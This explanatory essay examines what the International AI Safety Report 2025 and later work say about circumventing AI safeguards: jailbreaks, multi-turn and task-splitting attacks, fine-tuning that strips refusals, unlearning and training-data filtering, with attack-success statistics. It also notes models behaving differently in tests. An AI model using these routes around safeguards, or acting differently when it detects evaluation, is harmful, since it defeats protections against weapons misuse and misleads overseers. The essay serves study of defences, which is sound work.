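# The International AI Safety Report 2025 on whether safeguards against AI misuse can be circumvented

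## What the report is and how it was written

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) surveys existing research on what advanced AI can do, what harm it might cause and how developers could reduce that harm. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the work, and 96 experts took part. The UK government published the report on 29 January 2025. It has more than 1,300 references and covers subjects from deepfakes to the water use of data centres. On misuse, it covers how AI companies try to keep people from using their products to break into computers or build weapons, and how much effort it takes to get past those measures.

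The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are a familiar example. The report does not cover the risks of "narrow" AI, such as a program that only plays chess or only ranks search results.

### Commission and authorship

The report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The 29 countries present, including the United States and China, agreed with the European Union to support a "state of the science" report on the most capable AI. As host, the UK chose Bengio to chair it and supplied the staff. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the second day of the summit, set the terms. The report would summarise the best existing research rather than produce new material, and it would make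 no recommendations on policy or regulation. Bengio's team therefore had no mandate to attack models or test filters, so the measurements of safeguards cited in the report come from other people's experiments.

In February 2024, the UK government published the report's rules of procedure in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*. They give the chair the final decision on the scope, choice of writers and wording. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still object can ask for a footnote or appendix recording their view. The UK government named the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one inspiration for these rules, but they give governments no vote on the text.

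The first version, the Interim Report, was published as *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) and was ready for the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. It had 75 contributors, including panel members from 30 countries, the EU and the United Nations. A section near the end is titled "Differing views". The full version, originally due in the last quarter of 2024, came out a few weeks late, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. It had 96 contributors, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had joined the bodies that nominate panel members. Its contents list has no section on differing views, although the contributors write that they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major".

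Twenty-eight people make up the writing group of the 2025 report, alongside Sören Mindermann as scientific lead and Daniel Privitera as lead writer. Most work at universities or research institutes, and none lists a developer of AI models as an employer. AI companies commented before publication, and the listed industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI is not on the list, though it is on the one for the 2026 edition. Under the report's rules, no company or government could insist on a change. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the publication, goes a little too far in saying that neither industry nor government had any influence over the content. Some panel members are officials, from the US Department of Commerce and the European AI Office for example, and the same page credits industry leaders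 with valuable input.

The report is best read as a literature review with an unusually large number of expert readers and one editor who made the final decisions. It has no official force. According to its disclaimer, it does not represent the views of any government that supported it or of any individual contributor, including Bengio. Governments did not endorse its contents by nominating panel members, although the membership notice for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* panel commits members to promoting the findings in their own countries.

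Two shorter Key Updates followed on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The first covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. The *Second Key Update* (2025), by Bengio and 68 co-authors, covered technical safeguards and risk management. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026. It has a narrower scope and includes evidence up to December 2025, and its list of nominating countries does not include the United States.

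### Which evidence counted

For the 2025 report, Bengio and the other writers considered evidence published before 5 December 2024. The most capable models then included GPT-4o and o1 from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini 1.5 Pro from Google. Between the cut-off and publication, OpenAI announced test results for a stronger model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front warning that AI capabilities had advanced since the report was written. The note contains no new results on safeguards, so the report describes them as they stood in late 2024.

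The International AI Safety Report 2025 describes options and their drawbacks but does not tell governments which to choose. It also does not tell them whether to act early on weak evidence or wait and risk acting too late, a choice it calls the evidence dilemma.

The International AI Safety Report 2025 also did not require its sources to have passed peer review, in which other researchers check a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. Its writers argue that the field moves too fast for that. Instead, they list signs of quality, such as describing methods clearly, admitting their limits, responding to objections in good faith, and representing earlier work accurately. A careful reader can check most of these. Another sign, that a piece "has been influential in the scientific community", is weaker, because many people can read and cite a paper that later turns out to be wrong.

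Many of the citations carry an asterisk. According to a note at the head of the reference list, this means the source is either a report published by a for-profit AI company or a preprint (a paper posted online without waiting for peer review) with at least half its authors working for such companies. The system cards for GPT-4o and o1, in which the developer describes each product and the tests it ran on it, have asterisks. So does much of the evidence on safeguards, because the companies that build the safeguards also run many of the tests.

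The asterisk flags a possible conflict of interest. A company can see things that outsiders cannot, such as its own filters and its users' traffic, but it also has a reason to make its product look safe. An asterisked report of success is therefore weaker evidence than an independent one, though an asterisked report of failure is, if anything, more believable than usual, because the company gains little by admitting it.

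A source without an asterisk may still come from an AI company. Two papers from 2022 cover training chatbots with human feedback, the technique behind most trained refusals. The one by Anthropic researchers has an asterisk because they posted it as a preprint, while the one by OpenAI researchers has none because a scientific conference published it. A preprint with four company authors out of ten would also have no asterisk. Some sources have an asterisk by mistake, such as the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, even though the initiative is a non-profit. According to the note, the classification relies on the affiliations that authors list and is not exhaustive. Many unmarked sources are preprints by academics, which reviewers may not have checked either.

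### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model or product from helping someone do harm, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on who may have an account. The 2025 report's glossary has a narrower term, "guardrails", for constraints inside the system itself. A person circumvents a safeguard by getting the blocked help anyway, whether through clever wording or by altering the software.

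A safeguard can be built into a model or into the system around it. A model is a trained neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A system is the product people use, and it contains one or more models. For example, GPT-4 is a model, while the ChatGPT app is a system that adds a chat window and features such as web access and content checks.

A trained refusal is part of the model itself. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, which gives it general knowledge but no particular way of responding to requests. They then give it sample requests and mark its answers as good or bad, and training adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the good ones more likely. For example, if polite refusals to requests for help getting into a neighbour's locked house were marked as good, the model will tend to refuse such requests. The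 model learns to refuse from examples rather than from a written rule, and the refusal has to carry over to requests that were not among those examples.

A filter is a part of the system that is separate from the main model. It is often a smaller AI model that checks the user's message before the main model receives it, or the answer before the user sees it, and blocks whatever looks harmful. It works like an email spam filter, which blocks spam without changing the people who write it.

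A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse, without any change to the software. A universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so a person can use it throughout a long task and not only for a single question. The report's best-known finding on safeguards concerns how easily leading models can be jailbroken.

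Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training a finished model further on a dataset much smaller than the original one. A travel agency might fine-tune a general chatbot on a few thousand of its old emails to customers so that the chatbot answers in the agency's style. Developers use the same procedure to train models to refuse certain requests. Because fine-tuning shifts a model's habits toward whatever the new examples show, anyone able to fine-tune the model could also use it to weaken those refusals.

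With a closed model such as GPT-4o, users send their messages to a company's servers and never hold the weights. With an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama 3.1, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and alter it. The developer cannot recall those copies or, as the International AI Safety Report 2025 points out, make sure that every copy receives a fix. An open-weight model is open source only if it also comes with a licence to use, study, modify and share it and, on some definitions, with its training data and code.

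The last two terms concern how much difference AI makes. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. The glossary has no entry for the word, but researchers who test AI for dangerous abilities use it constantly. Imagine 200 people with a flat-pack wardrobe each. Half of them have the printed instructions and the internet, and the other half have a chatbot as well. If 60 people in the first group finish within an hour and 75 in the second, the uplift is

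75% − 60% = 15 percentage points.

Put another way, the chatbot made success 1.25 times as likely. This figure depends heavily on what the comparison group has access to. If that group had no internet access, the chatbot would probably look far more useful, even though it would be no better.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model, or its release, adds to what existing alternatives already make possible. A town library that buys a book on picking locks adds little to the risk of burglary if the shop across the road already sells it, but adds more if nobody in town could get the book before. The International AI Safety Report 2025 says that experts had come to broad agreement by 2025 that the release of open-weight models should be judged by marginal risk, and that this risk can in principle be negative, if a release lowers some risk.

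Uplift and marginal risk are easy to confuse. The glossary defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so marginal risk depends on how much the AI helps people do the harmful thing, how many people would try, and what else stands in their way. A large uplift on one step of a task can add very little risk if hardly anyone can manage the other steps. Disagreements about marginal risk are often about which baseline to use. A new open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with a search engine but almost none compared with last month's open-weight model.

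## What the report said about jailbreaks, and how ease is measured

The International AI Safety Report 2025 discusses jailbreaks in its Executive Summary and in three chapters, on technical challenges, testing, and training safer models. The wording varies between these sections. The report makes at least four separate claims about jailbreaks, some much better supported than others, and summarizing them as "safeguards don't work" would lose a lot.

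### Four claims of different strength

The report's safest claim is that people keep finding new jailbreaks, including for the most advanced models. One working prompt is enough to show that a model can be jailbroken, and the report cites 16 works on jailbreaking by prompts alone. Only three of these carry the asterisk that marks research by AI companies, so conflicts of interest are less of a worry here than elsewhere. The chapter on testing adds that developers at first failed to detect the jailbreaks in their own systems.

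The report also makes the stronger claim that jailbreaking is easy. Its chapter on technical challenges says users have consistently got past the safeguards of the best models "with relative ease", either by prompting or by making simple changes to the model itself. The Executive Summary instead says "low to moderate effort", and neither passage gives a number.

The report also says that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs", meaning outputs that hardly anyone would defend, such as instructions for building a bomb. "Reliably" here implies a guarantee, so the statement doesn't indicate how often safeguards fail. It would be true even of a model that refused 999 out of 1,000 such requests, if its developer couldn't guarantee that it would refuse the thousandth. The statement also covers more than jailbreaks, since a model can produce something dangerous by accident.

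The report says that it is "generally easy" to find new jailbreaks, but that it is unclear how widely people use them to cause harm "outside of a research setting". It introduces the second claim with "This being the case", which wrongly suggests that the uncertainty follows from the ease. How easy jailbreaks are to find doesn't show how often they lead to harm, which only records of misuse could show.

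The chapter on training has a table of five kinds of jailbreak, with a sample prompt and a sample reply for each. According to the caption, the replies are illustrations written by hand, not actual model output, and the best systems of late 2024 "now resist most of these methods". But the methods did work on the systems available when they first appeared, and people keep finding new ones.

This concession implies that "ease" depends on the user. Someone who copies a year-old prompt from a web forum will probably get a refusal. Someone who can invent a new prompt, or who knows where to find a current one, is far more likely to succeed. The International AI Safety Report 2025 refers to both as "users" without distinguishing them, although the first kind is far more common.

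### Adversarial training and its limits

The main way to make a model itself harder to jailbreak is adversarial training. Human testers or another AI model write prompts that get the model to misbehave. The developer then trains the model to refuse those prompts, and the testers look for whatever still works. Developers of major systems use adversarial training, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 says it helps, but only to a limited extent.

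The trouble is that adversarial training needs examples of failure, and nobody can collect them all. Even with a vocabulary of just 1,000 words, the number of possible 20-word messages is

1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰.

Most possible inputs to a model are gibberish, but no developer could check even all the sensible ones. Models that accept pictures have many more possible inputs, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 singles them out as especially vulnerable. Some requests are also hard to judge without context. A question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix might come from a worried parent or a poisoner, and the training example doesn't show which.

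Developers patch each weakness after it is discovered, and attackers look for the next one. The International AI Safety Report 2025 presents rapid response as more promising. In one study it cites, a system blocked more than 95% of attacks after seeing a single example of the same kind. If that result holds in ordinary use, developers would not have to foresee every jailbreak, because each new one would stop working soon after its first success. But someone would have to notice that first success, and the developer would need to control every running copy of the model.

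The Executive Summary's phrase "low to moderate effort" applies to models that have gone through adversarial training, not to every kind of safeguard. It doesn't describe the effort needed to beat a complete product with filters and account checks around the model. According to a separate sentence, "moderately skilled users" can often get round monitoring tools. These tools include detectors for AI-written text, so that sentence isn't only about dangerous requests.

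The International AI Safety Report 2025 concludes that "the advantage remains with attackers". This is slightly at odds with the summary box at the top of the same chapter, which states that a better understanding of the inner workings of models has advanced both attacks and defences "without a clear winner". The two statements can both be true if the new knowledge helped both sides about equally and so left attackers ahead. The report also suggests that this could change for closed models, because defenders at the company can study the inside of the model, while attackers on the outside cannot.

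### What changed between editions

The Interim Report of May 2024 had already said that users could circumvent safeguards with "relative ease", citing two works. Eight months later, the 2025 report made the stronger claim that users had "consistently" been able to circumvent the safeguards of state-of-the-art models. It cited 34 works, 18 of them on changing the model instead of prompting it. The judgement of how easy this was stayed the same, despite the extra evidence and a new generation of models.

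The 2025 report also softened a passage from the 2024 Interim Report. The Interim Report concluded that AI development at the time did not meet even the fairly low standard of "ruling out any specific overtly harmful behaviour" in situations that a developer could foresee, such as a user attempting a jailbreak. A developer could not, for example, promise that a model would never help with a bomb. The 2025 report says that developers "have not always been able" to prevent such behaviour, which is a weaker statement because it would be true of a developer who had failed only once. The Executive Summary's sentence about no method being reliable makes up for most of the difference, but someone who read only the technical chapter would get a milder impression in 2025 than in 2024.

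The 2026 report opens with a list of seven key developments since January 2025. None is specifically about jailbreaks, but two are relevant. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. These companies could no longer argue that their models were safe because they lacked the ability to do harm, so safety depended more on the safeguards. A successful jailbreak in 2025 might therefore have given users access to more dangerous help than one in 2023.

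Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often. Bengio and colleagues raise this as a problem for measuring dangerous abilities, since a model might not display them in a test. It could also distort measurements of safeguards. If a model refuses more often when a prompt looks like a test, its safeguards will seem stronger than they are in ordinary use.

### The o1 episode

The 2025 report's most concrete example of how easily safeguards can be circumvented is o1, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024. According to the report, users found ways around its safety training within days, and researchers publicised a reliable jailbreak just three weeks after release. The report uses this example to show that testing before release misses things.

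It is a good example of that, but a poor measure of effort. Maksym Andriushchenko (later a chapter lead on the 2026 report) and Nicolas Flammarion first posted the cited work in July 2024, about two months before o1 came out. Their method already worked on earlier models and carried over to o1, so they did not spend three weeks inventing an attack on it.

This is in one way worse for OpenAI than the usual account, because the weakness was already public when the company released the model. But it doesn't show how hard it would have been to find a jailbreak for o1 from scratch. Elapsed time also doesn't measure effort, since three weeks could involve a single afternoon's experiment or full-time work by a large team.

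### Measures that could give "effort" a unit

The 2025 report never gives a unit for the effort that jailbreaking takes. It variously describes jailbreaking as "generally easy", possible with relative ease, taking low to moderate effort, or taking "only moderate effort". A reader can't tell whether moderate effort means ten minutes or two weeks, or whether the person making it has a doctorate in machine learning. The field has not settled how to measure this since. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from the complaint that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

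The most common measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that obtain the blocked help:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts.

If a tester makes 200 attempts and gets help in 30 of them, the rate is 15%. That rate depends heavily on the model, the questions, the tester, and what counts as success.

The success rate can vary from almost 0% to almost 100% depending on the model alone. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, a 2025 comparison covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, reported rates from 2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small model from the French company Mistral. A general statement about AI safeguards can't describe both accurately. The rate also depended on wording. One kind of disguised request succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 33.8% for direct requests, so the disguise added about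 52 percentage points. The other 34 or so required no jailbreak, because the models answered direct requests at that rate.

A third of direct requests succeeded, which would be odd if all of them were plainly dangerous. Some of the models may have had very weak safeguards, and some of the questions may have been ones that a developer would be content to see answered. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) found this second problem in several widely used question sets, which count medical advice and arguments for extreme political opinions as harmful, although a developer may reasonably want a model to provide them. If 30 of the 100 questions in a set are ambiguous in this way, a model that answers those 30 and refuses the rest has a measured failure rate of 30%, even though its developer may find all 30 answers acceptable.

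Hollinsworth and colleagues built a set with only unambiguous questions, mostly about weapons of mass destruction, and found that attacks succeeded less often on it than on older sets. A high success rate on an older set therefore probably overstates how often the same attack would get help with the most dangerous requests, but the finding gives no reason to think the true rate is near zero.

The attacker's method can matter even more than the questions. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined defences with reported attack success rates below 10%, measured using automated attacks that each sent a single message. When people attacked the same defences over several messages, they succeeded more than 70% of the time. A determined person would follow up after a first attempt, but the automated attacks never did. The 2025 report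 cites this paper, which is some of the best evidence for the report's view that attackers were ahead. The citation has an asterisk, but that matters less for a paper reporting that defences failed.

Many tests still use one message at a time. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), a comparison of 15 models, argues that three of the best-known test sets understate the risk from someone who keeps trying, because they are single-turn by design. Cisco has a commercial interest in making AI systems look insecure because it sells products to protect them, but on this point its criticism is consistent with what Li and colleagues found.

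Another measure, closer to the everyday meaning of effort, is the number of attempts an attacker needs before one succeeds. The collection by Li and colleagues gives a rough idea of scale. It has 537 jailbreaks made up of 2,912 prompts, or about 5.4 prompts each. Sending five or six messages is not much work. However, the collection leaves out the time people spent on ideas that failed, which may have been most of the effort.

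Counting the hours experts need to get past the safeguards would capture those failures. This measure is also the easiest to interpret, especially for products with several layers of protection, where a single success may take days. But it is expensive, because a laboratory has to hire experts by the hour, whereas it can run 10,000 automated prompts overnight. A result from five experts may also reflect only how skilled those five were.

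Universality concerns how much an attacker gets for the effort. Two models could have the same attack success rate on a set of 100 questions, say 10%. On the first model, attackers may have needed a different trick for each of the ten questions it answered. On the second, one trick may have worked on all ten and would also work on the next ten on the same subject. Most people would say the second model is easier to misuse, but the success rate doesn't show this.

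### Hard cases

These measures all assume that it is clear when an attack has worked. Often it isn't.

A scoring rule that only checks for refusals counts a long, confident but wrong answer as a success for the attacker. If testers make 100 attempts and the model complies in ten, but only four of the answers are useful, the attack success rate is 10% under that rule and 4% under a rule that counts only useful answers. The 10% rate is better for judging whether training has taught the model to refuse, while the 4% rate is better for judging danger but requires a scorer who knows the subject. Many testers use another AI model for the scoring, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 warns that such a model may favour answers from models in its own family.

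Wrong answers matter more when the attacker needs many right ones. A serious weapons project would involve a long chain of questions. Assume that it takes 20 answers, that each is correct four times out of five, and that the attacker can't tell which are wrong. The chance that all 20 are correct is

0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012,

or about 1%. An expert would catch many of the mistakes, but an expert also needs less help in the first place. This is one reason not to read a report of a jailbreak, which usually shows a single answer, as proof that a model would carry a beginner through a project.

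A universal jailbreak, which works on every question, reduces the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt has a 1.4% chance of success and each of the 20 questions needs its own jailbreak, the attacker would need an average of 20 ÷ 0.014, or about 1,430 attempts. If the first successful jailbreak also works on every other question, the attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts to find it and 19 more to use it on the remaining questions, or about 90 in total. The success rate on the first question is the same in both cases, but the attacker needs about 16 times as many attempts when each question requires its own jailbreak.

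The hardest case is when someone asks for help in pieces. For example, a school might instruct its tutoring chatbot not to write pupils' essays. A pupil asks it for an outline, then a few facts for each heading, then a sample opening sentence, then corrections to a clumsy draft. The chatbot never breaks its rule, but the pupil ends up with most of an essay. Someone could similarly split a dangerous project into questions that each look like homework.

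Whether splitting a harmful task into harmless requests counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition. The International AI Safety Report 2025 uses a definition that requires the system to produce harmful content. No single reply is harmful in this case, so a test that scores replies one at a time would record an attack success rate of zero, even though the person has circumvented the safeguard. The report raises a related problem when it discusses methods for deleting dangerous knowledge from a model. It says it is unclear whether deleting a harmful skill would be enough if the model could still do the harmful task by combining harmless skills. The report doesn't connect this to its claims about how easily safeguards can be circumvented. Those claims might have been stronger if it had, since splitting up a task takes patience and some knowledge of the subject, but no skill at fooling a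 model.

### Current figures and what 50 attempts would do

The newest numbers come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacking AI models. Two of its benchmarks test safeguards against attackers who seek help with chemical and biological weapons. For each model, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards. In November 2026, that chance on the chemical weapons benchmark was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

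Both sound small, but attackers can try again. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects any other, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, each attempt fails with a probability of 98.6%. The chance that 50 in a row fail is 0.986⁵⁰, or about 0.49, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 51%. For Gemini 4 Neon, that chance is about 95%. The table below gives the same calculation for three models. The one-attempt columns are Gray Swan's results, and the 50-attempt columns are calculated from them.

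| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, 50 attempts | Biological, one attempt | Biological, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 51% | 2.9% | 77% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 69% | 3.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 95% | 6.2% | 96% |

On these assumptions, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts at GPT-6.2 Astra and after 12 at Gemini 4 Neon. Fifty attempts might take an evening. If the calculation described real attackers, "low to moderate effort" would still be enough to jailbreak the best models in late 2026, nearly two years after the 2025 report came out.

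It doesn't describe them very well, partly because of what Gray Swan counts. The benchmarks mix attacks that use one message with attacks that use several, so an "attempt" may be a whole conversation. In Gray Swan's public competitions, where people win prizes for breaking models, an attempt is a single message. If every conversation ended in a jailbreak on the fifth message, the success rate would be 100% per conversation but 20% per message. Comparing a benchmark figure with a competition figure therefore can't show that one model is safer than another.

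The competitions also supply the attacks for the tests. A figure of 1.4% is therefore an average over attacks by many people, and the attacks vary widely in quality. A real attacker doesn't choose among them at random. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they can't end up in a model's training data, which is sensible but makes the scoring harder for outsiders to check.

The larger problem is the assumption that attempts are independent, like throws of a die. Take an extreme case. Suppose that 2% of attackers know a trick that works 70% of the time, and that nobody else has any chance at all. The average success rate per attempt is

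0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014,

which is the same 1.4%. But after 50 attempts each, only about 2% of the attackers have succeeded, where the formula predicts 51%. The same thing happens if the variation is between questions. A model might always answer a few of them and never answer the rest, and in that case asking a forbidden question 50 times is no better than asking it once.

Other factors raise the real figure. A refusal often gives a hint about what triggered it, so a person can adjust the next message, as the human attackers did against the defences that Li and colleagues tested. Attackers also share what they find. A beginner who copies a working prompt doesn't have to repeat the work of discovering it, and starts with a much better chance than the average.

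Safeguards also change over time. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes an ongoing test of how models handle biology questions. Scores on it change from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. Someone who spends a month on a jailbreak may therefore be attacking several different systems without knowing it. A company may also close the account of someone who sends 50 alarming messages, and that person would then need another account to continue.

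Attackers had uneven success in Gray Swan's competition of November 2026. Over 12 days, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and broke through 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of messages. Only 1,179 people, about 26%, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. If each message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once. Some of the other 3,329 people may have given up after a handful of tries. At 2.8% per message, about three-quarters of people would have no success after ten messages, so early quitting could explain a good deal of the unevenness. Skill probably explains much of the rest.

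That 26% may be a better measure of ease than any rate per message, because it is a share of people. But participants needed to break only one model to be counted, and among the 24 models that Gray Swan ranked, the success rate per message ran from 0.3% for the hardest, GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the easiest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The participants had also chosen to enter a jailbreaking contest with prize money, so they were presumably keener and better at it than most people, yet about three in four broke none of the models.

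## Removing safeguards by changing the model

A jailbreak leaves the model unchanged, but a little extra training can remove its habit of refusing altogether. Someone who can train the model further therefore doesn't need to find the right prompt. The International AI Safety Report 2025 lists such "simple model modifications" alongside jailbreaks as an easy way past safeguards. The claim is better supported for modifications than for jailbreaks, because researchers can explain why modifications work and, for some models, nobody can prevent them.

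### Why further training undoes a refusal

A model learns to refuse from very few examples compared with the trillions of pieces of text it was first trained on. The International AI Safety Report 2025 warns that, because of this mismatch, refusal training may be unable to fully remove harmful knowledge. For example, a model trained to refuse questions about poisons may still retain the chemistry it learned from textbooks.

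A library could do something similar by throwing away a book's catalogue card. Most visitors would conclude that the library doesn't own the book, but it would still be on the shelf, and anyone could make it easy to find again by writing a new card.

The best evidence that a model keeps its harmful knowledge under the safeguards is how little training it takes to remove them. In 2023, researchers undid the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on only ten examples of harmful text. Ten examples are far too few to teach a model chemistry or computer security, so the model must have already learned whatever it could explain afterward. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier description of the same effect by Jain and colleagues, who wrote that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities.

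Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data undid a model's safeguards. A travel agency that fine-tunes a chatbot on its old emails may therefore end up with one that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original.

### Who can stop it

GPT-3.5 is a closed model, so the researchers had to fine-tune it through OpenAI's service. Such services still exist, and Bengio and colleagues list GPT-5 in the 2026 report as a model that customers can fine-tune. A company that offers fine-tuning receives the customer's training examples first and can reject harmful ones. It can also test the finished model, keep its filters in place and close the customer's account.

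Checking the fine-tuning examples isn't enough, because harmless ones can also weaken a model's refusals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, describe models that were fine-tuned to write insecure code and then gave malicious advice about unrelated subjects. A company that searched the examples only for dangerous biology would have approved that dataset, so it has to test the fine-tuned model as well as the data.

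The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options, and the International AI Safety Report 2025 calls restrictions on fine-tuning such models "infeasible". A licence can forbid harmful uses, but someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to obey it.

The developer can't take back a released model either. Hugging Face and GitHub, two websites that host models, can delete their copies. Bengio and the other writers think this deters many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. The writers give the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which fits on a USB stick. At two bytes for each of its 405 billion weights, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes.

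Many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, as Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 report. But one skilled person can remove them and post the altered model for anyone to download. According to the *Second Key Update*, many such models already exist, and modified image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Closed models have an advantage here only while their weights stay secret. Anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the filters the company runs around it. Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta released it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a model's weights up to December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

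### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

If refusals only hide dangerous knowledge, the developer could try to remove it from the finished model, which is called unlearning. Some methods train the model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities, and others edit its inner workings directly. The International AI Safety Report 2025 sets a demanding standard for unlearning, under which the model should be unable to show the unwanted skill in any language, even when someone tries to extract it or fine-tunes the model slightly. The methods of late 2024 didn't meet this standard. They often suppressed the information without removing it, and sometimes damaged useful knowledge as well.

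Incomplete unlearning can mislead the people who test a model. Unlike a refusal, which shows that a safeguard is at work, a wrong answer may lead testers to conclude that the model is harmless, when a little fine-tuning would bring the right answer back. Bengio and colleagues report in the *Second Key Update* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning.

Tamper-resistant training is an attempt to fix this weakness. The developer simulates the attack during training, for example by disturbing the model's internal state in ways that bring out harmful answers, and trains the model to stay harmless anyway. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing whenever a harmful subject comes up. According to the International AI Safety Report 2025, tamper-resistance techniques are immature and reduce efficiency, stability and performance on harmless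 tasks.

O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer. A step is one small adjustment to the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run a few thousand, so a defence that lasts 300 steps is hardly better than one that lasts 100.

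### Filtering the training data

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge for an attacker to restore. The non-profit research group EleutherAI took up this idea because, as it explains in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, suppressing knowledge after training is only plausible when people use the model through an interface that the developer monitors. Open-weight models have no such interface.

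O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, they first removed biology documents that might be relevant to weapons.

The full filter had two stages. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list, which cleared about 92% of documents using almost no computing power. A small AI model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. This took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the last phase of training, the word list alone would remove 9.36% of documents, while both stages together removed 4.96%, so the second stage kept nearly half of the documents that the list had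 flagged.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with a multiple-choice test about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. A model can get 46% of the original test right by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they made two stricter versions, one of which doesn't show the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On tests of unrelated knowledge, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

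The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology texts of the kind the filter was meant to remove. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly disabled circuit breaking, but it didn't improve the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions.

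Ten thousand steps is less than it sounds. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the bill is

2 × 17 × $3 ≈ $100.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is cheap but expect getting the data to be harder. The researchers who made the biology test and its companion datasets reported spending more than $200,000, and truly dangerous data would probably be harder to collect. If that is right, filtering mostly stops people who lack expertise, because someone who could write the missing material has less need of the model.

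An attacker can also supply the missing information in the prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it and did well. Adding circuit breaking to the filtering prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The weakness to supplied passages matters less than it seems, because a person who can find the right passage could read it without the model.

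Filtering training data seems to work for removing factual knowledge, but much less well for preventing harmful behaviour. Other researchers had filtered out toxic and harmful text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can catch, while a tendency to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular document. Filtering might keep a model from explaining how a virus spreads between animals, but it wouldn't stop the model from writing a threatening letter. Filtering is also difficult for computer security, because the skills that help someone break into a system are largely those of a good programmer, and few developers would want to sell a model without them.

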